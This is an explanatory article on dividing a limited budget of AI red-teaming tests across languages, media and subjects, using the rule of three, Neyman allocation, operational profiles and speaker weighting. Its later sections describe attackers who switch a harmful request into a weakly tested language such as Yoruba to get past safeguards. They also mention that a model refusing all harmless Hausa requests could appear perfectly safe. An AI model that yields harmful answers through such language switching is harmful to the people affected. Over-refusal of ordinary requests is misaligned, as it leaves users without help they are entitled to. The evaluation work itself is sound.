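# Choosing what to test when AI inputs have a long tail

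## Why evaluators have to choose what to test

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI system behave harmfully, so that its developer can measure or repair the failures. A tester might pose as a customer of a pharmacy's chatbot and try twenty different ways of getting it to recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller. The name comes from war games, where a "red team" played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers took it from them, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the term is now broad enough to cover both manual attacks and automated methods that are hard to distinguish from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of standard test questions.

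General-purpose AI systems accept text, speech and pictures, in many languages, on nearly any subject. No team can test all of these inputs, so evaluators have to choose what to test. Dividing the inputs into cells helps them choose. Each cell is one combination of input features that a tester can examine separately, such as spoken Egyptian Arabic questions about medicine. Typed English questions about medicine and spoken Egyptian Arabic questions about tax are each a separate cell.

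Most cells see little use, and these form the long tail. A public library has the same pattern. A few novels go out every week, while thousands of other titles are each borrowed once a year but together make up a good part of all loans. Much of the long tail consists of low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak them. Telugu has tens of millions of speakers in southern India, yet *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) classes it as under-resourced, along with Swahili.

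Coverage means which cells testers have examined, and how thoroughly. A food inspector who visits every restaurant in the city centre and none in the suburbs has covered only the centre, however many visits that takes. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", as the main objective of AI red teaming.

The failure rate of a cell is the share of test inputs that produce a harmful response. If 3 of 150 questions to the pharmacy chatbot get dangerous advice, the failure rate is 2%. Studies that use hostile prompts call this the attack success rate. The rate depends on the test conditions and the grader as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from September 2026, reports that the model failed on about 5.3% of a set of harmful requests when it had no standing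 instructions. It failed on about 0.5% of the same requests on the company's consumer website, where it receives safety instructions before each conversation. A stricter grader would raise both figures.

### Six thousand cells

Suppose a system handles 100 languages, three media (text, speech and images) and 20 subjects. That makes 100 × 3 × 20 = 6,000 combinations. At 300 tests each, full coverage takes 1.8 million tests.

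The grid is coarse, too. It leaves out dialects, and splitting every language into just two would double the bill. It also leaves out culture, although the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

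Prompts that resemble what speakers of a language really write are scarcer than computing power, and so are graders who can tell whether an answer is harmful. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 100 harmful requests to a small model in each of six languages, and the whole job, including machine translation and machine grading, took about two hours on a laptop. At that pace, one laptop could run 1.8 million tests in 250 days, and a company with a data centre could finish far sooner. But Gaikwad notes that translation strips out slang, euphemism, and religious and political references, and one of the Yoruba figures in the experiment rests on six responses that no Yoruba speaker had checked.

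Skilled human effort is even scarcer. One Anthropic contractor spent roughly 74 hours sending over 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, all about cybersecurity. At the same pace, 1.8 million requests would take more than 20,000 hours.

### What a clean run rules out

The figure of 300 tests comes from a piece of statistics called the rule of three. Let *p* be the true failure rate in a cell. One test drawn at random from the cell passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that probability is under 5%, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck, and statisticians reject the value of *p* that would have required it. The highest failure rate that survives is the 95% upper bound, and it solves

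(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so that *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For 300 tests without a failure, the exact bound is 0.99% and the rule gives 1%, so these tests rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when some were claiming zero mortality for keyhole operations. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can exclude only a death rate above 3%. Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Excluding a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, 0.1% takes 2,995, and 0.01% takes 29,956. On the grid of 6,000 cells, moving the target from 1% to 0.1% raises the total from 1.8 million tests to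 about 18 million.

The bound applies to whatever group the tests came from. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* extends the rule to subgroups of patients by age and gender, each with its own sample size, and cells need the same treatment. Imagine an evaluator who runs one test in each of the 6,000 cells and sees no failure. The average failure rate across the grid is then below about 0.05%, which sounds excellent. But each single cell has had one test, and one clean test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Less extreme samples still leave wide margins: in the experiment above, Gaikwad saw no failures on 50 English prompts of one type, and the interval around that zero reached 7.1%. (The rule of three would give 6%; Gaikwad used a slightly different method.)

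Even the full programme would miss some failures. If every one of the 6,000 cells had a true failure rate of 1%, about 290 would each pass all 300 tests by chance.

The rule requires independent tests, but many are not independent because test writers often produce families of similar prompts by rewording the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. The correction is approximate, but similar results within families certainly raise the bound.

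The other condition is that the tests must be a fair sample of the inputs that matter. A test run with no failures in English puts no upper bound on the failure rate in Swahili unless something links the two. Tests can also be unrepresentative within a single language. Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the listed prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. Those were ordinary queries, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the lists match what real attackers type.

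### How narrow testing is now

The survey by Yong and colleagues gives the best count of the gap in research. They collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops run under the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They discarded the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models, then recorded which languages each remaining paper studied.

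In 2020 they found six papers on English alone and one that covered any other language. By 2024 the numbers were 118 and 35, so the gap had widened from 5 papers to 83 even though work on other languages had grown. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Papers on less-studied languages mostly cover many at once, which leaves little room to study any of them closely. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, alongside some 30 other languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that the language was English, so readers have to work out from the datasets how widely the findings apply.

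The survey stops at 2024, and its two-word filter will have missed some relevant papers. But its venues were chosen because they were expected to be more linguistically diverse than the big machine learning conferences, so the imbalance in the field as a whole may well be worse.

Papers are also only a proxy for what companies do before a release. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published developer reports. Twenty of the models offered wide multilingual support, and five of the reports described safety training and red teaming in several languages. Some of the other developers may have tested in several languages without reporting it. Yong and colleagues observe that developers who did such testing mostly chose languages in which they had also fine-tuned the model, where it would be expected to do best.

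More recent evaluations are broader but still cover far less than the whole grid. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), which makes 112 combinations. The headline rate pools all seven languages. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) used 18 languages. Neither list includes Bengali, Swahili, Telugu or Yoruba.

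A red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. The report says red teams have an advantage over benchmarks because they can adapt to the system they are testing and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. But teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. The outcome also depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

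In Kaur's analysis, how reassuring it is when a red team finds no failures depends on how often its full campaign would find one in unsafe models and how often it would find one in acceptable models. Suppose those rates are 90% and 10%. A campaign that finds nothing then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the rate for acceptable models is 85% instead, the same result divides the odds by only 1.5. Developers almost never publish either rate. They also can't treat the hundreds of prompts in a campaign as hundreds of tests, because each attempt builds on the last, so the whole campaign counts as one trial under the rule of three.

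Running the exercise again does not help much if the organisers recruit in the same way. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes this point about coverage, and Gaikwad offers a medical parallel. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, the clips that read blood oxygen through a fingertip, mostly on people with light skin. The calibration was sound for those people, but after decades of clinical use, researchers reported that the device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on the original group would never have revealed this disparity.

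### Five cells and a thousand tests

In a small example with invented numbers, a developer can run up to 1,000 tests on a system with only five cells.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 conversations | Average tests to find one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 70% | 1% | 700 | 100 |
| Hindi text | 20% | 2% | 400 | 50 |
| Swahili text | 6% | 5% | 300 | 20 |
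| Spoken Egyptian Arabic | 3.5% | 10% | 350 | 10 |
| Yoruba with images | 0.5% | 20% | 100 | 5 |

Overall, 1,850 of every 100,000 conversations go wrong, or 1.85%. The three smallest cells account for 10% of use and about two-fifths of the failures. A real developer would not know the failure rates before testing, but this example includes them so that readers can work out what each way of dividing the tests would achieve. Even with only five cells, running 300 tests in each would take 1,500 tests, which is more than the budget allows.

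How to divide the 1,000 depends on what they are for. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating how probable failure is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) sorts the available methods by these tasks. Software engineers also test in order to fix the software. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts "operational testing", which draws inputs in the proportions expected in real use and so gives an estimate of reliability, with "debug testing", which looks for bugs to remove.

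English matters most for estimating the overall failure rate. If the developer estimates a 1% failure rate for English but the true rate is 2%, the overall rate is 2.55% instead of 1.85%. The same mistake about Yoruba with images raises it only to 1.95%. But a precise average can still hide a very bad cell. Yong and colleagues reworked published scores for several older models in ten languages and found that Vicuna averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness but scored 18 in Bengali.

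If the aim is to find failures, the order reverses, because a thousand tests of Yoruba with images would reveal about 200 failures, compared with about 10 from a thousand tests in English. Many of the 200 would probably be repeats of the same problem.

The best cell to test first changes again if the goal is to repair failures. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all the failures in a cell have one cause, which the developer can remove after seeing a single failure. In English, finding that failure takes 100 tests on average, and the repair prevents 700 failures per 100,000 conversations, or 7 per test. The figure is 8 per test for Hindi, 15 for Swahili, 20 for Yoruba with images and 35 for spoken Egyptian Arabic. Spoken Egyptian Arabic is therefore the best place to begin repairing, although it is neither the most used cell nor the one with the highest failure rate. Real cells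 contain many separate faults, and a repair in one language may help in another, so the ranking could change as the developer learns more.

Frankl and colleagues reached a similar result in general form. They modelled each fault in a program as a region of the input space that a repair removes, and compared methods by how reliable the program was afterwards. Neither operational nor debug testing was always better. The method that found more failures sometimes left the program less reliable than the other method did, because it found faults that users would hardly ever encounter.

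The aims do overlap. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that finds individual failures while estimating the probability of failure. Any reasonable plan for a thousand tests will serve each aim to some extent, but the plan that serves one best will serve the others less well. All the calculations above treat failures as equally bad. Frankl and colleagues made the same simplification, and noted in a footnote that the consequences of bugs can vary greatly in practice.

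## Testing in proportion to the people affected

Suppose again that every failure does the same harm. The expected harm from a cell is then proportional to its share of use times its failure rate. Before testing, a developer can estimate the share by counting conversations, but they have to run tests to learn the failure rate.

Use is therefore the best guide available at the start, and often a good one. In the five-cell example, shares of use differ by a factor of 140, but failure rates differ by a factor of only 20. Ranking the cells by use gives almost the same order as ranking them by number of failures, with only Swahili text and spoken Egyptian Arabic changing places. Cutting the English failure rate by one percentage point would prevent 700 failures per 100,000 conversations, while the same cut for Yoruba with images would prevent 5.

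The moral argument for proportional testing is that each person at risk should count equally, because dangerous advice about a painkiller does as much harm in English as in Yoruba. If two cells have the same failure rate, moving tests from the larger to the smaller means fewer people benefit from what the tests uncover.

### The operational profile

Software engineers have divided tests this way for decades. John Musa, a software manager at AT&T's Bell Labs, wanted to deliver more reliable programs faster and at lower cost. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) explains how to build an operational profile, which lists a system's operations and the probability of each. Testers then divide their effort in proportion to those probabilities, so if they have to stop early, the most used functions have already had the most testing.

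Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a StickyMinds article for software testers, gives an example in which 500 test cases are allocated for a call-forwarding service, adapted from a real AT&T project. Fax handling received 85 of them, or 17%, in line with its share of use. Within fax handling, however, the testers chose among kinds of input, such as forwarding to a local number, with equal probability, regardless of how often each occurred. They also adjusted how often each test ran to allow for critical operations. A chatbot developer who copied this scheme would allocate tests to Hindi text in proportion to its use, then might give each Hindi dialect the same number.

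AT&T applied Musa's wider method to two releases of a telephone switching system, and problems reported by customers fell by a factor of ten. The method also included reliability targets and a choice of design and code reviews, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the profile.

Musa thought that teams worried too much about finding usage figures. The business side of a company often has them already, or a team can take them from an earlier release. Such figures are less reliable for a language model. The call-forwarding service had a short list of operations that callers could not add to, whereas people find new uses for a chatbot all the time and switch to another language when the model gets better at it.

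### Neyman allocation

Splitting the 1,000 tests in proportion to use would give 700 to English text, 200 to Hindi text, 60 to Swahili text, 35 to spoken Egyptian Arabic and 5 to Yoruba with images. This split is sensible, but a different one would estimate the overall failure rate more precisely. Because 99 in 100 English tests pass, their results vary less than those in the riskier cells, and a smaller sample is enough to estimate the English failure rate.

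To make this exact, let cell *h* have a share *W*ₕ of use, a failure rate *p*ₕ and *n*ₕ tests. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is σₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). The evaluator estimates the overall rate by multiplying each cell's observed failure rate by *W*ₕ and adding up. With independent tests, the variance of that estimate is

Σ *W*ₕ²σₕ² / *n*ₕ.

One more test in a cell that already has *n* tests lowers this sum by *W*ₕ²σₕ² / (*n*(*n* + 1)). Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that giving each successive test to the cell with the largest reduction produces the best possible division at every budget. Starting from the proportional split, an extra test of Yoruba with images lowers the variance about 13 times as much as an extra English test, so it pays to move some tests across. Moving them stops paying when the reductions are equal. At that point *W*ₕσₕ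 / *n*ₕ is about the same in every cell, which gives

*n*ₕ = *n* × *W*ₕσₕ / Σ *W*σ,

where *n* is the total number of tests. This is Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

For English text, *W*σ is 0.70 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0696. For Yoruba with images, it is 0.005 × √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.0020. The five values add up to 0.1232, so English text gets 56.5% of the tests and Yoruba with images gets 1.6%.

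| Cell | In proportion to use | Neyman (rounded) | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 700 | 565 | 200 |
| Hindi text | 200 | 227 | 200 |
| Swahili text | 60 | 106 | 200 |
| Spoken Egyptian Arabic | 35 | 85 | 200 |
| Yoruba with images | 5 | 16 | 200 |
| Standard error of the overall rate (percentage points) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 1.85%. It is only slightly smaller with Neyman allocation than with proportional testing, although proportional testing would need about 1,160 tests to match it. Equal testing is clearly worse for estimating this rate because it leaves too few tests for the cell with 70% of the conversations.

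Proportional testing measures the smallest cell poorly. Yoruba with images fails 20% of the time, the highest rate of any cell, yet the chance that all five of its tests pass is 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Five passes rule out only failure rates above 45%. With Neyman's 16 tests, the chance that all pass drops to 3%, but 16 passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of 17%. Neither plan is designed to measure this cell well, because it counts for so little in the average.

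Higher costs can further reduce the number of tests a small language gets. Morikawa and colleagues give a version of the formula for tests with unequal prices, in which each cell's share is proportional to *W*ₕσₕ divided by the square root of the price. If a Yoruba test costs four times as much as the others because graders are hard to find, the 16 tests become 8, so the same shortage that left the language untested also reduces its share.

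### Trying it on language models

Neyman's formula also requires the standard deviation in each cell, which depends on the failure rate that the tests are supposed to reveal. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to avoid this problem.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap model as a stand-in for the model under test. The small model answered every question ten times. The researchers treated disagreement among its answers as a sign that a question was hard, and sorted the questions into five groups by the amount of disagreement. They then estimated each group's standard deviation from the small model's consistency and used those estimates to divide the expensive human labels among the groups.

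Their most detailed comparison used questions from a cleaned-up academic test with 57 subjects. They compared each method's squared error with the error from picking questions at random, without any groups. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size produced 91.4% of that error, averaged over five budgets, and using equal numbers per group produced 90.9%. Their approximate Neyman rule produced 83.7%, close to the 82.8% for an ideal version that used the true standard deviations. Using size alone therefore cut the error by about 9%, and adding information about variability roughly doubled that reduction. Across four benchmarks, the rule needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random picking for the same precision.

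The five-cell example gives similar figures. The variance under its proportional plan is 97% of the variance from 1,000 conversations drawn at random, and under its Neyman plan it is 84%.

Some of these differences are within the noise. At a budget of 100 labels, the approximate rule beat the ideal one by five points, which can only be luck. Equal division also did as well as proportional division partly because the method makes four of its five groups the same size. In the five-cell example, where one cell is 140 times as large as another, equal division has a variance 68% higher than proportional division. Liu and colleagues measured correct answers to questions with a known solution. They note that open-ended responses are harder, because grading errors can hide errors in the estimate. The same difficulty applies to judging whether a response is harmful.

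Without a stand-in model, testers can run a small pilot in each cell to estimate the standard deviations for the formula, but the resulting allocation can be badly wrong. Ten pilot tests in English have a 90% chance of finding no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula gives no further tests to English, the cell with 70% of the users.

Morikawa and colleagues compared ways of dividing tests among groups, using an artificial population that resembles a long tail. Its five groups ranged from 50,000 items with a 2% error rate to 1,000 items with a 35% error rate. Pilot-based plans had between 4 and 79 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, depending on the method and the budget. Dividing the tests equally had at most 1.5 times the ideal's squared error. Their own method draws a random but plausible variance for each group, given the data so far, and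 tests wherever the drawn values imply the largest improvement. A group with few tests has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method keeps testing it. The method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal.

They found the same pattern with real online comments and a program that classified them. With 2,000 labels to allocate, the ideal plan assigned 703 to the comments about which the program was least confident, and their method assigned 695. A plan based directly on early estimates assigned 1,506 and had 34 times the squared error. An evaluator without good information about failure rates would do better with a simple rule than with a sophisticated formula and a tiny pilot.

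### From a sample to a deployment

Developers want to know about far more conversations than they can test. For common failures, they can extrapolate by multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations. If the overall failure rate is 1.85%, a billion conversations will produce about 18.5 million failures, and the standard error of the proportional plan's estimate becomes 4.2 million.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of conversations is much less useful when the failure is so rare that no test has shown it. A thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from queries that appear safe. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it has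 refused still has some small probability of getting a harmful answer, which the paper calls the query's elicitation probability. Evaluators can measure this by asking the query repeatedly, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

They then look at the most dangerous queries in the sample and ask how much worse the worst query becomes as the sample grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, suggests that under fairly general conditions −log *Q*(*n*) falls as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by the same fraction.

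Suppose that fraction is one half, and that the worst query in a hundred has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the harmful answer. The base-10 logarithm of that probability is −8. It becomes −4 for the worst query in a thousand, −2 for the worst in ten thousand and −1 for the worst in a hundred thousand. A developer who stopped at a thousand queries would have seen no probability above 1 in 10,000, but extending the line to a hundred thousand queries predicts that the worst one would produce the harmful answer one time in ten. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest values in the sample.

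Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models that Anthropic released in 2024. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the largest test went only three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

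The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They note that users may apply a model in new settings and that attackers may adapt to it, for instance by choosing the cell where it is weakest.

A change in the mix of languages is enough to break the assumption. If Swahili's share in the five-cell example doubles to 12% at the expense of English, the overall failure rate rises from 1.85% to 2.09% even though the model has not changed. A developer with a separate estimate for each cell can recalculate the average with the new shares. But the proportional plan runs the fewest tests on the smallest cells, which have the most room to grow. It ran only 60 tests in Swahili, so its Swahili failure rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.8 points.

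### Which users to count

The available figures for weighting tests by use disagree widely. In *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of 600 conversations from a large public collection of chatbot logs, 76.3% were in English. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, puts English at about 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8% of the conversations but 19.4% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, three of the world's largest languages, appeared once each. The logs come from a site where people compare models, which attracts enthusiasts. An evaluator who treated these logs as an operational profile would run almost no tests in those three languages.

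English is even more dominant in the instructions that programmers write into software that calls a language model. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that 84.66% of the prompts whose language could be identified were in English, and the rest were in 61 other languages. These figures describe programmers more than the people their software serves, because an English prompt can tell a model to answer customers in Hindi. The prompts mention 151 languages and dialects in all.

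OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active ChatGPT users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share since July 2023. A testing plan based on the 2023 mix of languages would already be out of date.

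These data assign each person to the language of most of their messages, so someone who writes in Hindi at home and English at work is counted under only one language. OpenAI's related usage dataset, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding product. A developer has better records of its own traffic than any outsider, but it has to decide whether to count users, conversations or messages, and whether to include people who use the model through another company's software.

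A deeper problem with weighting tests by current use is that use partly reflects how well the model already works. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot, from 54,841 regular users in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. They compared how often people used each language with models' scores on a knowledge test in that language. For languages with scores below about 65, use was flat and generally less than a hundredth of English use, even for Arabic. Above that score, use tended to rise with the score. Models averaged 41.3 in African languages, which were almost absent from the conversations. People in Africa and Asia chatted in English more often than the number of English speakers there would suggest.

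The likely explanation is that people try their own language, get poor answers, and switch to English or give up. Daepp and Slaughter also cite an estimate that countries where low-resource languages predominate have adoption rates 20% below what their wealth, population and internet access would predict. If an evaluator then gives these languages few tests because they have few users, the harmful answers remain and usage stays low. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes a similar vicious cycle in training. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models and use models as graders, and both practices work best in languages that models already handle well.

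The evidence for the loop is suggestive but incomplete. Daepp and Slaughter stress that their descriptive study can't establish what caused the pattern. They sampled early adopters, up to 250 per country, and models have improved in many languages since 2024. The growth in Uzbek and Burmese fits the idea that better models bring in new users, though cheaper access could also explain it.

A Yoruba speaker who types in English faces the English failure rate, so English tests protect that person. Yoruba tests protect the people who already write in Yoruba and those who will start once the model improves. The second group may be large, but an evaluator has to forecast its size. Evaluators could reasonably weight cells by expected use over the life of the model instead of by last month's traffic.

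### Speakers, languages and the choice of τ

Counting all speakers of a language avoids the feedback from quality to use. Another possibility is to treat every language alike. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put both options into one formula. If language *l* has *n*ₗ speakers, its share of demand is

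*d*ₗ = *n*ₗ^τ / Σ *n*^τ,

where the sum runs over all languages and the exponent τ (the Greek letter tau) is a choice. At τ = 1, demand is proportional to speakers. At τ = 0, every language has the same share. They multiply each language's share by how well a technology works in it, relative to the best possible performance, and add up the results to get a single score between 0 and 1.

The same formula can divide tests between languages. For example, one language might have 100 million speakers and a failure rate of 1%, and another 1 million speakers and a failure rate of 20%. Setting τ = 0.5 divides the tests in proportion to the square roots of the speaker numbers, which are 10,000 and 1,000, so the first language gets 10/11 of the tests and the second gets 1/11.

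| τ | Tests for the larger language, of 1,000 | Tests for the smaller language | Weight of one speaker of the smaller language, relative to the larger | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 909 | 91 | 10 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 10.5% |

The system is the same in all three rows. Whether its developer reports a failure rate of 1.2% or 10.5% depends entirely on τ.

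The fourth column shows the main objection to low values of τ, which is that giving languages more equal weight gives people less equal weight. At τ = 0, the plan counts one speaker of the smaller language as much as 100 speakers of the larger one. In general, that number is the larger language's speaker count divided by the smaller's, raised to the power 1 − τ. Someone might accept this to keep a language alive, or because its speakers have no other product to turn to, but neither reason follows from the aim of preventing as much harm as possible.

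The choice of τ changes which languages come first. When Blasi and colleagues asked where improvement would raise the global score most, values near 1 favoured populous languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favoured languages with many speakers and poor technology, including Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Low values favoured very small languages, including North Sami and Warlpiri. The world has some 6,500 languages, so at τ = 0 a budget of 1,000 tests would run out before most languages had received one.

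*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists the number of speakers in India for English and the 22 languages that the constitution recognises. Hindi has 691.6 million and Bodo, a language of the north-east, has 1.6 million. If 1,000 tests are divided among the 23 languages in proportion to speakers (τ = 1), Hindi gets 442 and Bodo gets 1. At τ = 0.5 they get 183 and 9, and at τ = 0 each language gets 43. Telugu, with 94.5 million speakers, gets 60, 68 and 43 tests at these three values, so a large but neglected language has little to gain from a lower τ. Telugu would benefit most if developers took speaker numbers seriously in the first place.

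At present, tests mostly aren't distributed in proportion to the people affected. Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's users predicted the number of research papers about it better than the number of users did. Even τ = 1, which weights every user equally, would send more tests to Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than current practice does.

Speaker numbers also have faults. The Indian figures include second and third languages, so a Bodo speaker who also knows Hindi counts twice. Some speakers have no internet access, and some would write in English however well the system handled their own language. A developer could reasonably use speaker numbers to correct its traffic figures rather than replace them.

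### A minimum for small languages

Khanuja and colleagues kept τ at 1 because they wanted to measure the benefit to people, and they measured inequality separately with the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. It is 0 when a technology works equally well in every language and approaches 1 when it works in only one. To spend a limited budget for labelling training data, they gave each successive example to the language where it would most improve the two measures combined. An evaluator could allocate tests in the same way, while still measuring how many people benefit separately from how unequal the results are.

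A simpler way to protect small languages is to guarantee each one a minimum number of tests. The fairness argument is that someone who uses a product in Hausa gets the Hausa failure rate, however good the average across all users is. Peppin and colleagues point out that people in neglected languages may be exposed to harmful answers without knowing that the safeguards are weaker. Companies don't routinely list the languages a model supports, so users can't easily find out. Peppin and colleagues call for developers to report which languages they cover and how the model performs in each, and for surveys of which languages safety work leaves out. They don't propose a minimum number of tests.

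In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found that 189 were wholly or mainly about English. They reviewed only publications written in English, which they acknowledge is an instance of the bias they describe.

The paper proposes sorting languages into six tiers by the amount of digital text and other resources available, then testing about 20 to 25 languages, with at least two from each tier and a mix of regions and scripts. Developers would publish the gap between English and each tested language, as well as the worst gap. They would also report how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything in Hausa would otherwise get a perfect safety score. The paper calls safety claims for a multilingual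 product a "distributional promise", meaning that they have to hold across languages and not just on average.

In the five-cell example, the worst gap is 19 percentage points, between English text and Yoruba with images. A Yoruba speaker would learn far more from seeing that gap published than from the average of 1.85%. But testing two languages in a tier protects speakers of the tier's other languages only to the extent that results carry over between languages.

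There is also a statistical argument for a minimum, whatever one's view of fairness. An evaluator needs some tests in every cell to use Neyman's formula or to notice that a neglected cell has become dangerous. Morikawa and colleagues warn that optimising a single average can leave little of the budget for small groups, and they recommend a minimum quota for each.

With few cells, the quota makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise. Suppose the developer guarantees 100 tests to each of the five cells and divides the rest by Neyman's formula. English text then gets 499 tests, Hindi text 201 and the other three cells 100 each. Yoruba with images goes from 5 tests to 100. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.41 points, slightly worse than the 0.39 from pure Neyman allocation but slightly better than the 0.42 from testing in proportion to use. On the grid of 6,000 cells, however,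 the same guarantee would take 600,000 tests, so a developer with a smaller budget would have to cover some cells less than others.

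## Testing where an attacker would look

Weighting tests by use works for accidental harm, because people come across harmful answers in the cells they use. But someone who wants a harmful answer can choose where to ask for it, and will try cells that other people hardly ever use.

The argument for putting the weakest cells first has four premises:

1. Attackers can choose their cell. They don't have to write in their own language or stick to text.
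2. Switching is cheap. Free software can translate a request into Yoruba in seconds and translate the answer back.
3. Attackers can find out which cell is weakest, either by trying several or by reading published research.
4. One harmful answer may be all they need, so it makes no difference to them how few other people use the cell.

If all four hold, the risk from attackers depends on the highest failure rate in any cell. In the five-cell example, the average failure rate is 1.85%, but an attacker who picks Yoruba with images gets a failure rate of 20%. If that cell's share of use fell from 0.5% to 0.05% and English took up the difference, the average would drop to 1.76%, but the attacker's rate would still be 20%.

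Computer security specialists have long reasoned this way. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that red teams should examine the ordinary software around a model as well as the model itself, because attackers "exploit the weakest link in a system". Every language and medium a model accepts could be another weak link.

### Security games

Game theorists analyse such problems as Stackelberg security games. A defender commits to a plan for dividing limited resources among several targets. An attacker observes the plan and picks one target. Each side's gain or loss depends on the target and on whether the defender has protected it. The defender therefore works out how the attacker would respond to each possible plan and chooses the one with the best result for itself.

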